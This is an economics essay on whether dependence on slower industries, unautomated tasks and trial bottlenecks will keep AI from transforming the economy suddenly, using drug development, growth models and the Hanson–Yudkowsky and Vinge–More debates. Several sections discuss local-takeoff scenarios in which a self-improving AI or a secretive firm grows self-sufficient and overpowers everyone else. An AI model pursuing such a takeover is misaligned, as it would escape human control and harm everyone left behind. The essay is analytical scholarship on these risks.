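# Economic interdependence as a brake on rapid technological change

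## What it means for technologies to depend on one another through trade

Economic interdependence means that each technology or firm relies on others for inputs, customers and knowledge. A drug company buys chemicals, glass vials and electricity from other industries, sells to hospitals and pharmacies, and must follow a regulator's rules. Economists and historians have long studied how such links affect the speed of technological change, and artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. If AI and robots become able to do most or all human work, the economy might change radically within a few years, or the slower industries around them might make the change much more gradual.

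Drug design shows the argument for gradual change in its simplest form. Designing a drug means finding a molecule that acts on a chosen part of the body, usually a protein, and AI has made that search much cheaper. Santoro (2026) reports figures from the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, which took about eighteen months and $2.6 million to get from a chosen protein to a candidate ready for its first safety tests. The same work used to take four to six years. Even if design became nearly free and instant, someone would still have to test the drug in people. *Step 3*, a patient guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes three phases of human trials: several months with 20 to 100 people, up to two years with as many as several hundred patients, and one to four years with 300 to 3,000. After that, the regulator reviews the results, a factory has to make the drug in quantity, and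 doctors have to choose to prescribe it.

The history of one real drug gives a sense of the proportions. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, came out of a company called Nimbus, which began its computer search for a molecule in late 2011 and applied to start human trials in November 2019, according to LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus' Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), a post by the company's chairman. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. That makes about eight years of design and a little over seven years of everything else. Had design taken no time at all, the drug would have arrived roughly twice as fast. This is a large gain, and it is also nowhere near the gain in design itself. (Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is in dispute, since Nimbus mixed physics-based simulation with machine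 learning. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) calls it the closest to approval of any candidate with a claim to the label; as of October 2026 no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval.)

### Four kinds of brake

"Trials and factories are slow" runs together four separate reasons why links between technologies and markets can delay change.

A firm may need inputs that other industries make. If drug design is nearly free, drug companies will have many more candidates to test, and each one needs trial sites, nurses, test batches and vials. Unless the suppliers of those things expand too, the candidates will have to wait. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that more than half of trial sites are already short of capacity, though Bain is a consultancy that sells advice on the subject. Drug Target Review expects AI to cut the time from target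 to preclinical candidate to between 13 and 18 months, but expects scaling up manufacturing to take as long as before. Economists track purchases between industries with an input-output table, a national account of what each industry buys from every other. The column for pharmaceuticals lists its purchases of chemicals, glass, transport and so on, and the column for glass lists what glassmakers buy. The table measures these purchases in money, so it is a poor guide to how badly a buyer needs a cheap input, such as the vials that hold a vaccine.

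Gains can also stall because part of a process does not improve at all. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues calculate a project's length by dividing the time that AI can compress by the speed-up, then adding the time that it cannot compress. Their hypothetical laboratory project takes 36 months, with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of physical experiments. If the thinking and writing become a hundred times faster but the experiments do not speed up, the project still takes 12.2 months. If the experiments also become 25 times faster, except for three months in which cells or animals have to grow, the total falls to 3.6 months. Further improvement in AI could not bring it below three months, because the growing time is fixed.

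People disagree about how much of a clinical trial is fixed in this way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that better-designed drugs would bring trials down to about a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its length, because a company must recruit patients and follow them for the same time however good the drug is. Teslo concedes that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Early stopping matters more for a disease that kills in months than for one that develops over decades.

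Equipment and working practices may have to change together. Economists use the term technical interrelatedness for cases where an owner cannot replace one piece of equipment without changing others that fit it, and habits and procedures can be just as interdependent. A laboratory that produces results in a week gains little if ethics committees take between 50 and 138 days on average to approve a study, a range cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues. They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers what would limit the acceleration. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. The sample is tiny, but there are historical parallels. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the historian Paul David's description of factory electrification as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business."

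Finally, investors hold back until they can see customers and a return. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict the human response so well that 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials succeed, against 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To prove that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and wait three to five years for enough of them to break a bone, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Better knowledge of which molecules work has not been enough to attract the money. Approval doesn't guarantee buyers either. Sotyktu, the existing rival to zasocitinib, went on sale in 2022 with high expectations but took in only $291 million worldwide in 2025, according to pharmaphorum.

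Several of these brakes can slow a single trial at once, and they need different remedies. For example, building more trial sites relieves a shortage of sites, but in a trial that measures fractures, it doesn't make participants' fractures happen any sooner.

### Complements and substitutes

A lagging input matters less if something else can replace it. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas can for coal in heating a building. They are complements if they are worth more together, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Drug designs and drug trials look like complements, because designing more drugs does not help patients if none of them are tested.

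Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose the price of design work falls by half relative to the price of trials. If the elasticity is 2, companies will use four times as much design for every trial, and their spending on design relative to trials will double. If it is one half, they will use only about 1.4 times as much design for every trial, and their relative spending on design will fall by about 30 percent. The dividing line is an elasticity of one. Below it, an input that becomes cheaper also shrinks as a cost share (the fraction of total spending that goes to it), and the scarce input holds output back.

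The drug industry's record fits an elasticity below one. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites an estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite decades of progress in computational design and automated screening. Trials account for much of the increase. The trend does not measure the elasticity directly, because trials became more expensive for reasons unrelated to design, but cheaper design did not keep the total cost from rising.

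People can also invent substitutes. A surrogate endpoint is a biological marker that predicts the outcome doctors care about. Bone density, for example, predicts fractures, so a company can scan patients' bones instead of waiting years for fractures to occur. But Teslo describes a twelve-year effort to qualify bone density for this use in osteoporosis trials, and blames the delay more on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval route than on any gap in the science. So two inputs can be strict complements this year and fairly good substitutes in fifteen years, and much of the dispute over AI is about how quickly that shift could happen.

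### Late start, slow pace, low ceiling

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to general use. The economist Zvi Griliches studied the diffusion of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers adopted in the middle of the twentieth century. According to Griliches (1960), adoption followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere. It was slow at first, fastest around the midpoint, and then slowed again towards a final level. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957) had already summarised the differences between regions with three numbers for each curve: when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. Late starts were due to suppliers, because breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area and seed companies had to set up there.

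The same three numbers are useful for drugs. If trials and review always take eight years, and the number of AI-designed candidates entering them doubles every year, patients see no benefit for the first eight years. After that, approvals also double every year, provided the usual share of candidates succeeds. The fixed delay postpones the growth in approvals without slowing it.

Approvals can keep doubling every year only if trial sites, patients and factories do too. If the number of sites can grow by only 10 percent a year, approvals will eventually grow by 10 percent a year, however many designs are waiting. Starting earlier would not speed up this slow growth.

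A low ceiling can appear without the other two. Every drug company could switch to AI design within a couple of years and find that a new drug still costs most of what it did before, because most of the money is spent on trials and on the drugs that fail in them. Early figures suggest something like this. Santoro describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80 to 90 percent passed Phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half. In Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works in patients, the success rate was the usual 40 percent or so. The consultants put the overall chance of reaching the market at 9 to 18 percent, up from 5 to 10. The sample is small, and the estimate assumes ordinary results in Phase 3. Doubling the odds would still be worth a great deal. Faster design alone would not raise the ceiling further, though AI that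 could predict which proteins drive a disease might.

### The speed of AI and the speed of the economy

All of this could hold even if AI improves very quickly, since the past gives little reason to expect the economy to change at the same speed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, while US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Over fifty years, 2 percent growth makes people about 2.7 times richer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no model with validated numbers that leads from technical capability to social change. AI progress and economic change can also slow down for separate reasons. AI research has complements of its own, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers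 human labour, computing power and data as inputs that might run short.

Growth rates sound alike until one works out the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | about 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10 percent | about 7 years | 2.6 |
| 30 percent | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Writers on AI often define explosive growth as growth of the whole economy by at least 30 percent a year, many times faster than today's rate. At 30 percent, the economy would almost triple in size during a four-year Phase 3 trial. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and contrasts this with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement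 between the two groups largely to how seriously each takes production bottlenecks.

### Four positions

Some writers argue that no technology can advance much faster than the economy it trades with. An AI firm buys most of what it uses and sells most of what it makes, so they expect it to grow roughly in step with the economy around it. They therefore think a local takeoff, in which one firm, country or AI system leaves everyone else behind, is unlikely. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect growth to speed up, but slowly, because of weak links, the necessary tasks that machines do not yet do and that limit total output however much the other tasks produce. Others argue that firms, workers and public institutions must change how they operate before they can benefit from a new technology, which takes years however good the machines are. The opposing view is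 that AI and robots able to do every job could also build the chips, power plants and factories they need. This could bring them close to autarky, or self-sufficiency, and lead to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, and several others for this possibility.

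## The case that no technology outruns its trading partners

In 1998 the philosopher Max More argued that even a machine far more intelligent than any human would change the economy gradually, because it could do very little without everyone else. He was answering Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who expected almost the opposite. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this a singularity, a point beyond which our existing models of the future stop working.

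Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, whereas people can try one out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in designing better machines. He thought the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

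More was one of thirteen critics in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, organised by the economist Robin Hanson. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that it would quickly become far superior, and doubted even more that everything would then change within hours, days or weeks. A superintelligence, he argued, would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It might reason very quickly, but it would still have to wait for builders to build and organisations to reorganise. A drug designer with a perfect molecule, for example, still needs a trial site. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which the superintelligence would speed up the rest of the economy a little as it did more business with it, but would mostly work at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

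He expected physical change to take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, already existed when the superintelligence appeared. He also thought the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were. A few would not speed up the economy much, but if they were widespread, it would change faster. This dependence on numbers is a bigger problem for More's view than it seemed in 1998, because AI models are software, and a company with one copy can run as many as its computers can handle.

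In his reply to More, Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. Another critic thought that any breakaway group would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge answered that such a group would soon have its own infrastructure. He also expected new technologies to be so superior, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. He acknowledged that these were conjectures. Someone would still have to supply the materials and machines for the new infrastructure, and Hanson took up that problem the following year.

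### Dreams of autarky

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson accused his fellow futurists of a shared bias toward imagining technologies that need far less from the rest of the world than real ones do.

Hanson's argument starts with where wealth comes from. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Today a distant factory assembles a product from parts made in other distant factories, which buy their materials from somewhere else again. All this transport costs far less than it is worth, because people who specialise in one thing, close to others who do the same, become much better at it. Hanson suspected that people still intuitively pictured the self-sufficient tribe. That is a guess about psychology, and the economic argument doesn't depend on it.

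Hanson then went through some popular forecasts and found the same assumption in each. European farmers who settled in the Americas could largely support themselves, using methods that mostly worked there too. A space colony would have to make almost everything it used, because lifting goods into orbit is expensive. He pointed out that self-sufficient towns under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone is interested in building them.

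Self-copying factories were another case. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had come to favour a general-purpose factory about the size of a refrigerator that would turn designs and a few standard chemicals into any ordinary consumer product, and could also make another factory like itself. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical capital used in it at about 5 percent. Building things atom by atom would directly lower the cost of only that 5 percent. To lower the cost of nearly all of manufacturing, someone would also have to automate the entire process, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, and fit it all into one device.

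If the 5 percent became free, and the resources it had tied up were equally productive elsewhere, total output would rise by about 5 percent, which is less than three years of growth at 2 percent a year. If the whole 15 percent became free, output would rise by about 18 percent, or roughly eight years of growth. These one-off gains are closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because they leave out new products and new uses for things that have become cheap. But a technology that transforms only manufacturing can raise output much more than that only through its effects on the other 85 percent of the economy.

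Hanson mainly argued against what he called a local singularity, an extreme case of local takeoff in which one small group, perhaps with a computer program that keeps improving itself, pulls ahead until it can take over everything. For that to happen, progress in the group's field would have to depend only on earlier progress in the same field, which a small team could keep producing at will. That progress alone would also have to be enough to overpower everyone else. Hanson knew of no technology like this. Computer chips, for example, keep getting harder to shrink, and the industry keeps managing it because a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem.

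He conceded that high levels of self-sufficiency are physically possible and that small isolated units are becoming more capable. But small connected units are also improving and remain far more capable, so he expected people who had the choice to stay connected.

One of the essay's forecasts has held up badly. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test by passing for a human in a text conversation. A single language model can now converse on almost any subject, write software and prove theorems. Hanson underrated how much general knowledge one piece of software could hold. Yet despite that general knowledge, these models are far from self-sufficient. Companies train them on text that huge numbers of people wrote, and run them on chips that no country makes entirely by itself.

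### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

In 2008 Hanson used the essay to argue against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might become far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts from the debate. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10 percent.

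Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, as a better lathe helps to make a better drill, and vice versa. UberTool may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each one to work on the next. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

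The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart never suggested that the team might take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that hides its tools would lose much of that help.

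This is a single case, and because the team ran out of money, we can't learn much from it about what the team might have done with more. Yudkowsky also thought it was the wrong comparison, because Engelbart's tools helped engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the system that makes the improvements.

Hanson listed other reasons why a leader might not get far ahead. When firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers gain too. Information also leaks, and shared standards help competitors use it. In his view, the form of life we know had eliminated every trace of any rival form on Earth. Farming and industry had produced much less lopsided results, he thought, mainly because information had become much harder to contain.

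When Hanson reposted his essay during the debate, a commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that the firm to worry about need not be isolated. Google, in the commenter's example, uses what the rest of the world produces but doesn't share everything it builds, so its private tools can improve one another where outsiders have no access. It gives up only the money it could have made by selling them. This is a good objection. UberTool would presumably buy its electricity and steel like any other company, and benefiting from those purchases wouldn't stop it from hoarding its best products. Leaks, competitors who are nearly as good, or the lack of outside users might stop it, but those are separate claims that the division of labour doesn't establish.

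Yudkowsky's main economic reply was that a factory able to build more factories would contain its own supply chain. Hanson answered that production could be fully automated without being local, since different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky countered that computers typically did their own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending data costs almost nothing. That example now favours Hanson, because most people who use a leading AI model send their requests to a distant data centre full of specialised chips. But it is weak evidence about steel or motors, which cost much more to move than data.

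### Local growth and world growth

Hanson thinks it quite possible that the world economy will one day grow at a rate that would look absurd today, but he expects its parts to speed up more or less together. Yudkowsky noted during the debate that Hanson objected to the "local" part of his scenario, while most people who rejected it objected to the "fast" part.

His forecast is based on very long-run history. *Dreams of Autarky* estimates the world economy's doubling time in each of three eras, and comparing these estimates shows how much each transition sped up growth.

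| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Before agriculture | about 200,000 years | |
| Before the industrial revolution | about 1,000 years | about 200-fold |
| The last century or so | about 15 years | about 67-fold |

Hanson wrote in a 2008 article, quoted in Econlib (2008), that a third transition on the same pattern would speed up growth by between 60 and 250 times. He put the new doubling time at a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after a year, and one that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large.

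Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson didn't treat the pattern as a law. In the debate, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before. *Economics Of The Singularity*, as published in IEEE Spectrum, states that he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He complained on Overcoming Bias that this was too bold, because the last draft he sent said only that such a break "may" come.

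*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) uses a simple model of saving and investment. People who expect to be richer later need a reward for saving now. In the model, the return they require equals the rate at which they discount the future, about 3 percent a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per person. With growth of 2 percent, the required return is 5 percent. With growth of 30 percent, it would be 33 percent. Even the worst project that investors fund has to offer this return.

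A technology that sets off explosive growth therefore has to improve almost every kind of investment. Hanson argued that even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect, at least at first, because most of the price of electricity pays for transporting it. In 1998 he doubted that any single technology could meet this requirement, and thought that all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half. By 2008 he was writing that human-level machine intelligence would be enough. It fits the requirement fairly well, since almost every project uses human labour and a machine that replaced it cheaply would raise returns almost everywhere.

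More and Hanson drew different conclusions from the same dependence on trading partners. Hanson's forecast allows the partners to speed up too, whereas More expected slow partners to hold a superintelligence back. Trade ties the growth of different firms together, but it doesn't determine how fast they all grow, how soon the acceleration starts or where it ends. It also doesn't stop one technology from improving much faster than the others. Computing has done so for decades, but the computer industry has not taken over the world economy, because it still needs customers and suppliers in other industries.

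### Whether trade will go on paying

Trade has made people rich so far, and Hanson infers that it will continue to. Economists have a standard reason to agree, called comparative advantage, which is that even a firm that is better at making everything can gain from trade. Suppose that in one day an automated firm can make either 100 circuit boards or 20 tonnes of steel, while an ordinary supplier can make one board or one tonne. The firm is better at both, but it gives up five boards for each tonne it makes, while the supplier gives up only one. If the firm trades three boards for each tonne of the supplier's steel, both come out ahead.

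This is not enough to support Hanson's claim. Suppose the firm wants to double in size every month and the supplier can expand by 3 percent a year. The firm will soon be buying all the steel on offer, but it can make the rest itself, giving up five boards for each tonne, and keep growing. Trade still benefits the firm but no longer limits its growth. The supplier can hold the firm back only if making steel in-house is impossible, or so slow that the firm gains nothing by it.

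The output lost to self-sufficiency may not matter for long either. Suppose a firm that makes everything for itself starts with a tenth of the output it would have if it traded. If self-sufficiency lets it double its output every month, it makes up the difference in a little over three months. A trading firm that doubles every fifteen years has barely grown in that time. Self-sufficiency is a bad choice when it lowers output without speeding up growth, as has usually been the case. Hanson observes that when regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

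This argument would fail only if a firm or region cut off from the world could grow faster than those that stay connected. That hasn't happened so far because any single firm or region has only a small part of the world's skills, ideas and equipment. AI could change this for skills and ideas, since a company with millions of copies of a capable model could give each copy a different speciality and divide the labour among them. Hanson's history of small isolated regions would then be a poor guide, because the company would not be small in the way those regions were.

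A firm that can copy its software still needs mines, chip plants and power stations. If it doesn't own them, it has to buy from those who do, and its supply can grow only as fast as they can expand. Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen commentators in 1998, asked how small a group could be and still go on developing new technology indefinitely. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Hanson's case against a local takeoff is weaker the smaller that group can be.

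## The case that unautomated tasks hold back growth

Suppose one company made everything for itself. It would no longer have to wait for suppliers, but any necessary job that only people could do would still get done at human speed. Many economists who expect AI to change the economy gradually start from this point. Their argument is about tasks, so it applies to a self-sufficient company as much as to one that trades.

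The idea dates from the 1960s, when the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need fewer and fewer workers for each thing they make. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay roughly in line with everyone else's, or the musicians will find other jobs. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it can slow the growth of a whole economy.

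In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers can each make one pair of shoes or give one haircut a day. Everyone insists on one haircut with each pair of shoes, so 50 people make shoes and 50 cut hair. A new machine then makes shoemakers ten times as productive. Nine shoemakers are now enough, the other 91 people cut hair, and the economy produces about 91 of each. A further tenfold improvement raises output to 99 of each. Better shoe machines can never raise it past 100, twice the starting level. Near that limit, almost everybody is a hairdresser, and the economy grows only as fast as hairdressers get better at cutting hair.

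In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied Baumol's point to AI, suggesting that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." They treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation at least 200 years old, so they think we can learn something about it from the past.

The term "weak link" comes from a separate line of work. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its rocket boosters, brittle enough to leak. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of economic development, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Models of this kind multiply inputs together to get output, so output collapses if one input is missing, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic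 Complexity* (2025) explains. If a product takes ten steps and workers get each step right 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of the products will work. Making one step perfect raises this only to 63 percent.

In 2011, Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the AI chapter, added trade between industries to this account. A country with unreliable electricity makes less steel, and with less steel it builds fewer power stations, so one weak industry holds back others, which hold it back in turn.

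### The production function

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, turned these ideas into a model that could be fitted to American data. Drafts appeared in January and March 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November. Written for a list of separate tasks, the model's production function, the rule that turns inputs into output, is:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

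Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on let some tasks matter more than others. Z covers anything that raises output without improving a particular task, such as better-quality goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is below one, which makes the tasks complements.

A second equation describes how each task gets done. For task number i it is:

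Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ is the capital used on the task, meaning machines, buildings and software, and Lᵢ is the labour. The two ψ (psi) terms are productivities, meaning how much of the task one unit of capital or labour can do. Because the equation adds capital and labour together, either can do the whole task alone, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from labour to capital. So in this model a machine can completely replace a worker at any task it can do, but doing more and more of that task can't make up for neglecting the others.

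The formula is easiest to read when σ is one half. Both exponents then become −1, and if we set Z to one, the whole thing reduces to:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

This has the same form as Hebenstreit and colleagues' sum for a laboratory project, where the total time is thinking time plus experiment time. If Y₁ grows without limit, its term vanishes, but the other terms remain. With σ above one, the exponent inside the brackets would be positive, and a single unlimited task would make total output unlimited. The argument for gradual change therefore depends on σ being below one.

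### What happens when a task becomes unlimited

The size of the gain from unlimited software, or unlimited anything, depends on its cost share. In a competitive market each task earns its contribution to output, and in this formula that makes its cost share equal to its term's fraction of the sum in the brackets. If tasks with a combined cost share of s become unlimited, their terms fall to zero, because the exponent is negative. The sum shrinks to 1−s of what it was. Raising this to the outer power, σ/(σ−1), gives the factor by which total output rises:

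(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This calculation leaves all the other tasks exactly as they were. The people and machines that used to do the newly unlimited tasks stand idle. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, and are just as useful there, each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times the resources it had before. Multiplying the two factors together gives a larger gain:

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. With σ at one half, unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent if the freed resources stay idle and by about 4 percent if they move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines doing all cognitive work, which they define as anything a person can do remotely on a computer. About two thirds of US income goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. Output would then rise by 50 percent if the freed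 resources stay idle and by 125 percent if they move.

| Elasticity (σ) | Unlimited software, freed resources idle | Unlimited software, freed resources move | Unlimited cognitive work, freed resources idle | Unlimited cognitive work, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, based on published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Their examples use only the formula with idle resources. This choice makes little difference for software, where the gain is small either way, but a large difference for cognitive work. The 19 percent gain, which also appears in Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's work, applies to an economy where machines have replaced every accountant and programmer and none of them has found other work.

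The 78 percent figure is too high for the first few years, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician will take time to become good at the job. But over two decades, many would retrain, and young people would choose different careers. Spread over twenty years, a 19 percent gain adds a little under 1 percentage point to annual growth, and a 78 percent gain adds almost 3. With the usual 2 percent included, the economy would grow about 3 percent a year in the first case and about 5 percent in the second. Both formulas also leave out the extra machines and buildings that a richer economy could afford.

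The remaining weak links become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper, just as hairdressers end up with nearly all the jobs in the shoe economy. Jones uses this to explain why there are more radiologists now, and why they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them. Interpreting medical scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Jones expects the opposite outcome for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

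### Hulten's theorem

Forecasters can avoid guessing at σ by using a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one industry raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the improvement times the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. For an individual task, the gain is the percentage saving in cost times the task's share of costs. For example, if AI makes tasks that account for 4.5 percent of the economy 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by a little under 0.7 percent.

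The theorem implies that if the electricity and lipstick industries had equal sales, a small improvement in either would be worth the same, even though every industry uses electricity and no other industry uses lipstick. The sales figure already includes what other industries buy, so a forecaster doesn't need the rest of the input-output table.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 to forecast the effects of AI. Liang (2026) describes the steps in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, an essay for Chinese readers. Acemoglu broke occupations down into tasks, estimated which ones AI could take over and what this would save, and multiplied the two. He forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 percent a year. US productivity normally grows by 1 to 1.5 percent a year, so an effect of this size would be hard to detect.

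Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year, questioning some of Acemoglu's choices of data. As Jones and Tonetti report, they estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. The method doesn't settle much by itself, because the result depends on how many tasks AI will do profitably within the decade and how much it will save on each. AI has improved enormously since 2024, so such estimates from that year are probably too low now, though firms still have to put the systems to use.

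Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because large changes shift cost shares. Suppose software becomes ten times cheaper, σ is one half, and the freed resources move to other tasks. Output rises by about 2.8 percent, and even unlimited further improvement would add only another 1.3 percentage points. Treating software's cost share as fixed at 2 percent would instead give a 4.7 percent gain for every tenfold improvement. Holding the share fixed therefore overstates the value of very large improvements when σ is below one and understates it when σ is above one.

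It also treats the improvement as coming from outside. If AI helps invent better machines, improvements lead to more improvements, and working out the consequences requires a model of growth over time.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Before forecasting anything, Jones and Tonetti asked how much automation had contributed to past growth. They measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in capital and labour. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023.

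One of their results sounds odd at first. Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A shop replaces a cashier with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the cashier, so on that day the shop saves nothing. The savings come afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a cashier would have. This leads to a simple equation:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's cost share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

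The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. In the March version, Jones and Tonetti estimate it at no more than −0.1 percent a year for private business. Capital's cost share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 0.35 by 3.6 and subtracting 0.1 gives the 1.2 percent. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry they studied and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

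The claim that people have barely improved in seventy years leaves out gains from better education, which the official statistics count separately, as more labour. Jones and Tonetti guess that today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The machines would have become far more productive, but their tasks' share of total costs would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas capital's actual share in 2023 was 42 percent.

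This analysis requires knowing what fraction of tasks firms had automated at each date, which no official statistic measures. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, then estimated how far firms had automated each one in a series of years. These estimates imply that the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, firms automated a little under 2 percent of the tasks that people still did.

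In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that the use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. They were right to worry, because halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, as the March version does in one check, cuts the minimum gap between machines and people in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The choice of the elasticity, σ, matters less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 still removes at least 57 percent of productivity growth. The results would be more reassuring if people, or at least several different models, repeated the exercise.

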